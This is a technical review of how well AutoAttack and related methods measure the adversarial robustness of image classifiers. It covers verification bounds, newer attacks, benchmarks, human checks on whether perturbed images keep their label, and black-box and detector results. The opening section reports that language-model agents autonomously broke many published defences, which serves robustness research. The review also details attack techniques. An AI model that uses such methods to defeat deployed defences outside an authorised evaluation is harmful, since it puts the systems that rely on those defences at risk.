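Tramèr and colleagues say that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand. Their argument is convincing for a fixed attack like AutoAttack, since a designer can always build a defence that it fails to break, but less convincing for a program that examines each defence and then chooses or writes an attack.

Yao and colleagues (2021) built an early program of this kind, which searches for a good combination of known attack components for each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. It can only combine components it has been given, so it may fail against a defence that needs a new loss. A better fixed attack can also succeed in some cases where AutoAttack fails. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the Margin Decomposition attack, designed for models in which the gradient of one part of the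 loss dominates that of the other, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether a language-model agent can produce adversarial images when given the paper that describes a defence and the code that implements it. According to an earlier version of the study (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they started from over 600,000 papers, narrowed these down to 211 distinct defences with public code, and got the code for 46 of them to run. This gave 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defences and some defences have more than one implementation. They added 24 cleaner implementations from a self-study course on evaluating robustness.

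These are the shares of defences that the agents broke:

| Agent | Course exercises | Real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two agents do almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many of the real defences. The exercises implement published defences in simplified code, so much of the difficulty of breaking the real ones seems to come from working with messy research code rather than from knowing how to attack a defence.

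Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the agents' models could have seen in training. This probably didn't inflate the scores much, because in the earlier version the agents hardly improved even when the researchers gave them the paper describing the attack. The benchmark may also use simplified versions or poor settings of some defences, so breaking one of these doesn't prove that the original defence is broken.

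Even so, these agents, all from 2025 or earlier, broke 37% of the real defences without human help. AI agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so current ones could probably break many more. As with any other failed attack, an agent's failure to break a defence doesn't prove that the defence is robust, but testers can now have an agent attempt an adaptive attack on every new defence, not just those an expert has time for.

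## How close is AutoAttack to the true robust accuracy of ordinary classifiers?

AutoAttack can be wrong by tens of points on defences that add randomness, purification or components with useless gradients. But most models on RobustBench are deterministic networks that compute an answer in one pass through their layers and have gradients an attacker can follow. For two such networks, mathematical proofs show that AutoAttack's score is at most 0.64 percentage points too high. These two are unusual, though, because their designers trained them to be easy to verify. The evidence for ordinary adversarially trained classifiers is indirect. Stronger attacks usually lower their AutoAttack scores by less than 0.2 points.

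### Bounding the true value from both sides

An attack gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a verifier, a program that looks for proofs of robustness, gives a lower bound. Running both divides the test images into three groups: those with a successful attack, those with a proof of robustness, and those with neither. The gap between the two bounds is the share of images with neither.

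Exact verification is too slow for most networks, so verifiers use approximations that may fail to certify a robust image but never certify a vulnerable one. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), starts with the range each colour value can take under the allowed perturbation and computes the range of each unit, layer by layer, up to the logits. For a layer with weights W and biases b, inputs with midpoints m and half-widths r give outputs with midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The image is robust if the lowest possible margin over every wrong class is positive.

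IBP ignores the fact that all the units depend on the same input, so its ranges can be much too wide. Suppose the input is a single number x between −1 and 1 and the margin is

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

One of the two ReLUs is always 0, so the margin never falls below 0.5 and the classifier is robust. IBP allows both ReLUs to equal 1 at once, so its lower bound on the margin is −0.5 and the proof fails. A verifier called CROWN instead bounds each ReLU with straight lines. On this range, ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. These two bounds add up to 1, so the margin is at least 0.5 and the proof succeeds.

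### Two networks with narrow bounds

Ordinary adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbations that an attack finds, but the attack may miss worse ones. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) lowered an upper bound on the loss instead. At each training step, a verifier computes a lower bound on the margin against each wrong class. The cross-entropy calculated from these bounds is at least as high as the loss from any allowed perturbation. For most perturbation limits, their method, CROWN-IBP, starts with CROWN-style bounds, which are tighter early in training, and gradually switches to interval bound propagation (IBP).

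Croce and Hein attacked one of the resulting MNIST networks, and RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network from the same work. The published CIFAR-10 score comes from PGD with 200 steps.

| | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.38% | 44.73% |
| Published score under attack | 96.38% | 34.29% |
| AutoAttack | 93.96% | 32.64% |
| Verified robust accuracy | 93.32% | 32.24% |
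| Undecided images out of 10,000 | 64 | 40 |

On CIFAR-10, 3,264 images survived AutoAttack, and 3,224 of them are proven robust. AutoAttack therefore overstates the network's robust accuracy by at most 0.40 percentage points. PGD overstated it by between 1.65 and 2.05 points, so AutoAttack removed at least four fifths of PGD's error.

On MNIST, AutoAttack's result comes mostly from Square Attack, which alone lowered accuracy to 93.97%. APGD-T left accuracy at 94.88%, at least 0.92 points above the true robust accuracy. Results are similar for an older MNIST network by Sven Gowal and colleagues, also trained with IBP. Zhang and colleagues list its verified accuracy as 91.79%, and what appears to be the same network (clean accuracy is 98.34% in both papers) scored 92.83% under AutoAttack.

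### Why ordinary networks have no such bounds

Training for verifiability lowers accuracy only a little on MNIST, where Zhang and colleagues' network had the highest AutoAttack score of the nine that Croce and Hein tested. On CIFAR-10 it lowers accuracy a great deal. Carmon and colleagues' model, also from 2019, has 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% under AutoAttack, and even the second figure is higher than the verifiable network's clean accuracy.

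Even a network trained for one verifier may look hopeless to another. Zhang and colleagues trained four-layer networks with IBP and then computed their verified accuracy with three methods:

| Verifier | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 89.32% | 26.66% |
| CROWN | 34.74% | 17.32% |
| Convex adversarial polytope | 2.23% | 8.56% |

CROWN and the convex adversarial polytope, both based on linear relaxation, usually give tighter bounds than IBP. Here they do far worse because training had adapted the weights to IBP. True robust accuracy is the same throughout each column, so on MNIST the polytope method failed to prove robustness for at least 87% of the images, even though those images are robust.

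Ordinary adversarial training doesn't adapt the weights to any verifier, so we should expect loose bounds. It also produces large networks, which take a lot of computation to verify. According to Zhang and colleagues, the ratio of ordinary CROWN's computation to that of a forward pass grows with the number of layers times the number of units per layer. With 28 layers of 50,000 units, this product is 1.4 million, whereas AutoAttack needs fewer than 10,000 passes per image.

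RobustBench gives a provable figure for only one of its 99 CIFAR-10 entries at this limit. For Carmon and colleagues' model, the leaderboard supports no narrower range than 0% to 59.53%. The width of that range reflects a lack of proofs and is no sign that AutoAttack did badly. (Two entries have 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their true value is known exactly, since it can't be lower.)

AutoAttack's error of less than a percentage point on the verifiable networks also may not carry over to ordinary classifiers. IBP gives tight bounds only when many units can approach their extreme values together. A network like that probably behaves more simply within the perturbation limit, which would make its worst perturbations easier to find.

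### What better targeting finds

If AutoAttack missed many vulnerable images on ordinary models, a stronger attack ought to find some of them. One candidate is MultiTargeted, by Gowal and colleagues, which runs PGD once for each wrong class. RobustBench lists 11 CIFAR-10 models whose designers ran both attacks. Adding MultiTargeted to AutoAttack lowered the models' measured robust accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points, with a median of 0.04, or four images in 10,000.

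On two older CIFAR-10 models, MultiTargeted and AutoAttack agree almost perfectly even when run separately:

| Model | MultiTargeted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.03% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.07% | 53.08% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 88.36% | 88.50% |

This is reassuring, but the attacks are fairly similar. On CIFAR-10, APGD-T also targets each wrong class in turn, and it differs mainly in its DLR loss and adaptive step size.

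CIFAR-100 is a harder test of AutoAttack's targeting, because the ensemble targets only nine of the 99 wrong classes. MALT, an attack by Melamed and colleagues, chooses its nine by estimated distance instead of by logit. The estimates are accurate if the network is almost linear over distances about the size of an adversarial perturbation. On RobustBench, MALT lowered one CIFAR-100 model's score from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image, and another's from 38.83% to 38.77%, a difference of six. AutoAttack's cruder choice of targets evidently makes very little difference to its scores on these two models.

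### Imbalanced gradients

An attack can also fail because the two parts of its loss push the input in opposite directions. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied this in the negative margin, z_max − z_y, where z_max is the highest wrong logit and z_y is the correct class's logit. The margin's gradient is the gradient of z_max minus that of z_y, and if one is much larger, it determines the attack's direction, even when following the smaller one would have succeeded.

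For example, suppose the attacker can move a single input value t between −2 and 2, and there are two classes:

| t | Correct logit | Wrong logit | Negative margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

Suppose that near t = 0, the correct logit falls at a rate of 2 as t rises, and the wrong logit falls at a rate of 0.5. The negative margin then rises at a rate of 1.5, so PGD moves right. If the loss keeps rising in that direction, PGD ends at t = 2, where the classifier is still correct. An attacker who only tried to raise the wrong logit would move left and fool the classifier.

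The Margin Decomposition (MD) attack therefore uses only one part of the loss for the first 20 of its 100 steps, raising z_max in some restarts and lowering z_y in others. The remaining 80 steps use the full margin. In both stages the step size starts at 2ε and shrinks towards zero. Ma and colleagues describe the first stage as a search for a good starting point to replace a purely random one.

They trace part of the problem to label smoothing, a training technique that gives the wrong classes some of the target probability. It tends to flatten the wrong classes' logits, so the gradient of z_y dominates. When they added label smoothing to ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under MD went from 44.70% to 44.54%. Label smoothing had weakened the PGD attack without making the classifier more robust.

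To measure imbalance, Ma and colleagues take the colour values where the gradients of the two parts have opposite signs. They sum the absolute net gradient over the values each part dominates, then divide the larger sum by the smaller. A high ratio suggests that PGD may overstate accuracy, but it is a poor guide to how much. MART, a variant of adversarial training, has a higher ratio than Kim and Wang's model, yet PGD overstated accuracy relative to MD by 4.3 points on MART and 20.7 points on Kim and Wang's model.

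MD's advantage over AutoAttack is much smaller. Ma and colleagues modified AutoAttack by replacing APGD-T with a targeted version of MD and Square Attack with ordinary MD. The resulting ensemble gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 13 of 17 adversarially trained models, but on nine of these the difference was 0.05 points or less. The largest difference was 0.40 points, on Zhang and Wang's model.

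AutoAttack largely avoids the same problem because it includes attacks aimed at chosen classes. On Kim and Wang's model, untargeted APGD with the DLR loss left accuracy at 50.54%, MD at 39.91% and APGD-T at 35.94%. Counting the models an attack "wins" on can therefore give a misleading impression of how much AutoAttack misses.

### The Probability Margin Attack

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* keeps the two stages of MD and changes the loss. Its Probability Margin Attack (PMA) maximises

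p_max − p_y

where p_y is the probability of the correct class and p_max is the highest probability of a wrong class. The gradient of this loss is

p_y ∇CE + p_max ∇ log p_max

The first term pushes the image away from the correct class, and the second pushes it towards the leading wrong class. As p_max approaches p_y, the other wrong classes lose their influence. In the earlier example of an attack that has almost succeeded, the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have logits of 4.9 and 4.5. The class at 4.9 has 1.5 times the weight of the class at 4.5 under cross-entropy, and about 41 times under the probability margin.

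Like cross-entropy, the new loss has a zero gradient when the logits are so large that p_y rounds to 1 and p_max to 0. The logit gaps in Atzmon and colleagues' network are often in the thousands, so PMA would fail on many images unless the tester rescaled the logits.

The paper tests PMA on 29 leading RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A single run of 100 steps gave scores ranging from 0.03 points below AutoAttack's to 0.37 points above. In a timing test on an ImageNet model, PMA took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328, about 31 times as long. PMA followed by APGD-T scored lower than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time.

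The most informative experiment here combined PMA with 16 other gradient-based attacks, added one at a time, on ten CIFAR-10 models. On nine of them, accuracy under the full set was only 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack. After the first five attacks, the remaining twelve together broke at most five more images out of 10,000 on any of the nine.

The tenth model, which combines a robust network with a more accurate but less robust one, was an exception. The 17 attacks lowered its score from 68.06% to 67.07%. The last twelve accounted for about half of this drop, and there was little sign that the score had settled. This model had already stood out because its score under PGD with cross-entropy was 6.9 points above its AutoAttack score, compared with 2.2 to 3.0 points for the others. One exception among ten models is too few to establish a rule, but it is sensible to use more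 computation on a model with an unusually large gap between PGD and AutoAttack.

### A test on a million images

PMA's speed allowed a much larger test on CC1M, a set of one million images. CC1M was made by removing missing pictures, icons and statistical outliers from CC3M, a collection of captioned images from the web. The images have no ImageNet labels, so the test measures "relative robustness", the share of images on which the attack fails to change the model's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was right.

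For five leading ImageNet models, relative robustness fell from above 59% on the ImageNet test images to below 19% on CC1M. The number of images can't explain this drop, although the paper presents it as a gap between small and large evaluations. At an accuracy of 60%, a random sample of 10,000 images has a standard error of only about 0.5 points. The more likely cause is the change of images, and the paper acknowledges the mismatch between the two datasets. Many of the web pictures in CC1M probably show nothing that fits an ImageNet class well, and a model's prediction is easy to change when its confidence is low.

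PGD with cross-entropy gave robust accuracy scores about 3 to 12 points higher than PMA did. AutoAttack would have taken months on the full set, so it ran on 10,000 images, where its scores were 0.10 to 0.76 points below PMA's. A single PMA run, which takes little compute, was again close to AutoAttack, even on images far from the training data.

### AttackBench

Most papers on new attacks choose their own models, settings and limits on computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks under the same conditions. Each implementation could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and the benchmark recorded the smallest successful perturbation. Attacks that need a fixed ε, such as APGD, searched for the smallest ε that worked.

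The benchmark scores an attack by the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε. A better attack leaves a smaller area. For the reference curve, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. If ρ is the model's clean accuracy, ε₀ the size at which the reference curve reaches zero, and A and A* the areas for the attack and the reference, then

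optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Suppose a classifier labels two images correctly, and the smallest known adversarial perturbations have sizes 4/255 and 8/255. In steps of 1/255, ε₀ is 8 and the reference area is the average of the two sizes, 6. An attack that finds perturbations of sizes 5 and 8 has an area of 6.5, so its optimality is (8 − 6.5)/(8 − 6), or 75%.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, targeted APGD ranked first on both datasets, with an average optimality of 97.6% over five CIFAR-10 models and 99.2% over four ImageNet models. Untargeted APGD ranked second on CIFAR-10 (97.5%) and fifth on ImageNet (97.0%). BIM ranked third on CIFAR-10 (94.6%).

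An attack's implementation mattered as much as its algorithm. On ImageNet, the original code for untargeted APGD scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used cross-entropy and AdvLib used the DLR loss by default.

These results support AutoAttack's reliance on APGD, but the benchmark measures optimality by closeness to the best result among the tested attacks. The true smallest perturbation could be smaller than any they found, and an attack that matched the best result would still get a perfect score.

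### Could all the attacks miss the same images?

Suppose 4,000 test images are vulnerable and each of two attacks misses 50 of them. If their failures were independent, we'd expect fewer than one image to escape both. But if both attacks fail for the same reason, they could miss the same 50 images. We can't tell from the agreement between their scores which case we are in.

There are good reasons to expect different attacks to miss the same adversarial examples. The 17 attacks in the PMA experiment all follow gradients, and most are variants of PGD. Adversarial training also removes the perturbations that such attacks find most easily, so those that remain may be ones the attacks tend to miss. Designers compare their models by AutoAttack score, which favours models on which AutoAttack happens to fail. The verifiable networks were not trained against such attacks, which is another reason not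 to rely too heavily on their narrow bounds when judging ordinary classifiers.

Square Attack provides some independent evidence because it doesn't use gradients. Croce and Hein's results imply that, of the images Carmon and colleagues' model classified correctly, AutoAttack broke 3,016 and Square Attack alone broke 2,306, or 76% of that number. If the vulnerable images that APGD-T missed were about as easy for Square Attack as the rest, it should have broken roughly three quarters of them. But Square Attack, FAB-T and APGD-CE together broke only one image that APGD-T had missed. This is evidence against a large group of vulnerable images that only gradient-based attacks miss. It is much weaker evidence about images on which random search would also fail, which are probably the hardest to find by any method.

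I expect AutoAttack to overstate the true robust accuracy of an ordinary adversarially trained model by a few tenths of a percentage point, or perhaps by about a point if the architecture is unusual. This is a judgement based on how few additional adversarial examples further attacks now find. Only proofs that the surviving images are robust could rule out a larger error.

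## What does a robust-accuracy score leave unmeasured?

Even if an attack's score equalled the true robust accuracy, it would describe only one norm and one perturbation limit ε. It would depend on the assumption that a perturbed image still shows its original class. It would also count an image that the classifier barely gets right under attack the same as one that it gets right under any perturbation.

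### One limit is one point on a curve

For each test image, let d be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong, or 0 if the classifier is wrong already. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images with d greater than ε. Plotting this share against ε gives a curve, and a published score is one point on it. For example, take two classifiers and four images, with d in steps of 1/255:

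| Classifier | d for each image | At 4/255 | At 8/255 | At 12/255 | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 9, 9, 9 | 75% | 75% | 0% | 7.5 |
| B | 7, 7, 7, 20 | 100% | 25% | 25% | 10.25 |

At the usual limit of 8/255, A leads B by 50 points. But that lead depends on three images that survive by a single step, and B is ahead at both of the other limits. The average d is also the area under each curve, which AttackBench uses to compare attacks.

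An attack such as FAB gives the whole curve in one run, but an attack with a fixed ε has to run again for each point. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, did this with AutoAttack on undefended WideResNets. The table shows its success rates (%) on images of 32 × 32 pixels:

| ε | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces | ImageNet |
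|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 23.14 | 38.97 | 10.91 | 92.78 |
| 1/255 | 56.39 | 73.65 | 27.70 | 99.67 |
| 2/255 | 94.41 | 97.28 | 68.26 | 100.00 |
| 4/255 | 100.00 | 99.90 | 99.43 | 99.95 |
| 8/255 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

At 8/255, all four networks have no robustness. At 1/255, the attack's success rate ranges from 28% to almost 100%. The networks do different tasks, so this doesn't show which is better designed, but it does show that testing at a single perturbation limit can miss large differences in robustness.

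*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* found a similar loss of contrast between the scores of 42 models, each a linear classifier on top of a pretrained encoder (a network that turns an image into a list of features). After 100 steps of PGD under an ℓ∞ limit, the median share of initially correct images that were still classified correctly was 56% at 0.25/255, 18% at 0.5/255 and 1.3% at 1/255. At 1/255, most scores are so close to zero that they hardly separate the models.

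### How nearly did the surviving images fail?

The same paper keeps a record of how each image survived. Let M be the margin on the clean image over the strongest wrong class, and let L be the largest fall in this margin that a linear approximation predicts within the limit. Let D₁ be the actual fall after a single step to the edge of the allowed region, and D the fall after PGD. The three coordinates are:

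- margin slack, λ = M/L
- one-step shortfall, κ = (L − D₁)/L
- drift, ρ = (D − D₁)/L

The margin left after the attack, divided by L, is then λ + κ − 1 − ρ. With M = 3, L = 2, D₁ = 1.2 and D = 2.6, the coordinates are λ = 1.5, κ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.7, which leaves 0.2. The classifier still labels the image correctly, and robust accuracy records this but not how small the remaining margin is.

Drift helps predict which encoders will lose the most images as ε grows. Under an ℓ2 limit, encoders with more drift at ε = 0.10 tended to lose a larger share of their surviving images when the limit rose to 0.15, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was at least 0.5 for nine of the ten pairs of limits tested. The exception was the step from 0.30 to 0.40, because most encoders fail at the larger limit. Two encoders with the same score at one limit can therefore have quite different scores at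 the next.

The "budget" in the paper's title is the number of attack steps, which its main experiments raise from 10 to 200 at a fixed ℓ2 limit of 0.25. The share of images that survived fell from 60.1% to 8.4% for one vision transformer and by only 2.0 points for another. Much of the fall reflects the weakness of a 10-step attack, which a perfect attack wouldn't have. But the median drift in the 10-step runs already correlated with the size of the fall (0.81), while the survival rate in the same runs had almost no correlation with it (−0.006).

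The coordinates also helped predict which individual images a longer attack would break. On five of the encoders, researchers took the images that had survived 200 steps and attacked them again with 500. This broke 79 of the 283 images with both shortfall and drift above 0.7, and none of the 478 with both below 0.3.

The 42 encoders had no adversarial training, so these results may not apply to the models on RobustBench. Four robust encoders in the same study lost no images between 10 and 200 steps. Their median margin slack was 4 to 39 units higher than in ordinary encoders with the same architecture, so their surviving images were far from failing at this small limit.

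### Other norms

A classifier can score high under one norm and very low under another. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, keeps 88.50% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 but at most 16.7% at an ℓ2 limit of 2.0.

There is less evidence for recent models. *Auto-ART* tests leading CIFAR-10 models under several norms and reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness. It also summarises a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, who ran nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each on 16 models. The models did worse than random guessing when scored on the worst of these attacks.

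Both results depend heavily on the limit chosen for each type of perturbation, because any model will fail if one limit is large enough. Defenders of single-norm scores usually point out, reasonably, that these scores apply only to a stated threat model, but a designer who claims robustness in general should count the images that the model still classifies correctly under attack in every norm.

### Does the perturbed image still show its class?

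The perturbation limit of 8/255 is supposed to be small enough that the true label never changes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on their own CIFAR-10 network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The network has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, the highest "best known" robust accuracy on RobustBench's leaderboard.

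AutoAttack left 2,629 of the 10,000 test images misclassified. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 sorted the attacked versions of these images into the ten classes and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. The three people then did the same with the clean versions. On the attacked images, the people averaged about 64% accuracy and GPT-4 scored 44%. If people also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%.

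Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original class, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had produced a fairly convincing picture of another class. The rest showed no clear object.

A network that classified the attacked images exactly as people do would score about 90%, so the network that scored 73.71% is about 26 points short of a perfect score but only about 17 short of human performance. To reach 100%, a network would have to label some images "horse" that people see as something else. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from about 90% to 96.46%.

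The correction to 79.49% favors the network because the raters looked only at images it had got wrong, and removing some of those could only raise its score. AutoAttack would also produce different images for a different network, so corrected scores are comparable only if every model is tested on the same list of images.

The 90% ceiling could be too high or too low. Nobody checked whether people classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, and the attack was designed to fool the network. A perturbation designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further. But some of the human errors were not caused by the attack. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. If this means percentage points, they got about 89% of the clean versions right, and about 3 of the 9.5 points of human error would remain without any perturbation. Three raters from one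 research team are also too few to estimate the figure precisely.

Separate evidence points to a similar ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from model size, dataset size and data quality, to more than 200 training runs. The formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Their best network used a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude. The match with the human study is encouraging but could easily be a coincidence.

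Robust networks and people also disagree about images made without an ε limit. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust ImageNet classifiers labeled differently. Sixty people chose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

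The average has to be about 50%, because whenever two classifiers disagree and a person must side with one of them, exactly one classifier matches. The informative result is that none of the four did clearly better than the others, although their accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

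### Attackers who know less

Most real attackers don't have a model's weights. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, compared AutoAttack with a range of black-box attacks on robust ImageNet models at ε = 4/255. Many of these were transfer attacks, which compute a perturbation on a substitute network and try it on the target. The table shows success rates (%) with ordinary, undefended substitutes:

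| Target model | AutoAttack | Square Attack | Best other black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53 | 20.58 | 4.60 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84 | 16.05 | 4.29 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87 | 15.09 | 3.79 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01 | 8.90 | 1.63 |
| Swin-B | 27.14 | 8.71 | 1.28 |
| Swin-L | 25.98 | 8.65 | 1.65 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95 | 8.56 | 1.47 |

Models that resist AutoAttack better also tend to resist black-box attacks better, but this relationship disappears among the best models. AutoAttack succeeded on only 25.48% of images against one ensemble, the lowest rate for any model tested, yet several transfer attacks succeeded more often against this ensemble than against models with plain adversarial training. The ensemble combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network is vulnerable because it resembles the substitute models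 attackers use to craft transfer attacks.

The low figures in the last column also depend on the attacker's choice of substitute model. With robust substitutes, one attack's success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, higher than Square Attack's.

The main argument for measuring the worst case is that true robust accuracy doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. It is therefore a lower bound on the model's accuracy against every attacker who stays within ε, including those with better substitute models than anyone has tried so far. But AutoAttack only estimates this bound, and the bound doesn't determine how models rank against weaker attackers. Someone who mainly fears transfer attacks should test those as well.

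### Attacks that a detector can spot

Lorenz and colleagues object that AutoAttack's perturbations at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because a simple detector can spot them. To build the detector, they apply a Fourier transform, which measures how much of an image consists of coarse and fine patterns, and train a standard classifier on the result to separate clean images from attacked ones. One version uses the image, and the other uses the network's internal activations.

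On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the undefended network every time, but the image-based detector with a random forest caught every attempt. Detection was easier at higher resolutions on ImageNet, where the share of attacks that both succeeded and escaped this detector fell from 11.0% at 32 × 32 pixels to 4.3% at 64 × 64 and 0.7% at 128 × 128. Two older attacks that search for small perturbations, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's, escaped 41% to 53% of the time at all three resolutions, about as often as if the detector had guessed at random.

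If the test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the published scores imply that the image-based detector also wrongly flagged about a third of the clean ImageNet images at 128 × 128. The version that uses the network's activations had a false-alarm rate of about 3% and missed almost no attacks.

The comparison also gives AutoAttack a much larger perturbation budget than it needs. With a budget of 1/255, it still fooled the undefended 32 × 32 ImageNet network 99.67% of the time, and the image-based detector missed about half of those attacks. The activation-based detector missed only 6%, but none of the attacks tried to evade it. Other detectors have failed once attackers adapted to them, as the detector from "The Odds are Odd" did against Tramèr and colleagues. A detector is therefore a separate defence that needs its own adaptive test. The result shows that AutoAttack's success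 rate is a poor estimate of how often an attack would go unnoticed, but it doesn't undermine robust accuracy as a measure of whether perturbations exist.

### Other qualities, and a cheaper test

Robust accuracy is also a poor guide to how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it. Croce and colleagues analysed calibration, fairness, privacy leakage and performance under changes in the data separately from the leaderboard score. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities. It found that adversarial training improved accuracy on images from other domains, such as sketches, and made models rely more on shape than on texture, but lowered clean accuracy and made performance less even across classes.

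To keep such a large study feasible, Hesse and colleagues measured adversarial robustness with FGSM and PGD instead of AutoAttack. They divided the geometric mean of the two accuracies by clean accuracy. A model with 80% clean accuracy, 40% under FGSM and 10% under PGD would score √(40 × 10)/80, or 25%. They compared this measure with AutoAttack and reported "very similar conclusions".

The test that needs less compute may therefore be enough for broad comparisons between training methods or architectures, but it is much less suitable for judging a single defence. Withstanding FGSM raises a model's geometric mean even when PGD succeeds on the same images, so the mean isn't a worst-case score, and gradient masking can make both attacks fail. Only some of the 326 models had adversarial training, so agreement across the whole collection is weak evidence about the unusual defences on which PGD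 and AutoAttack disagree most.
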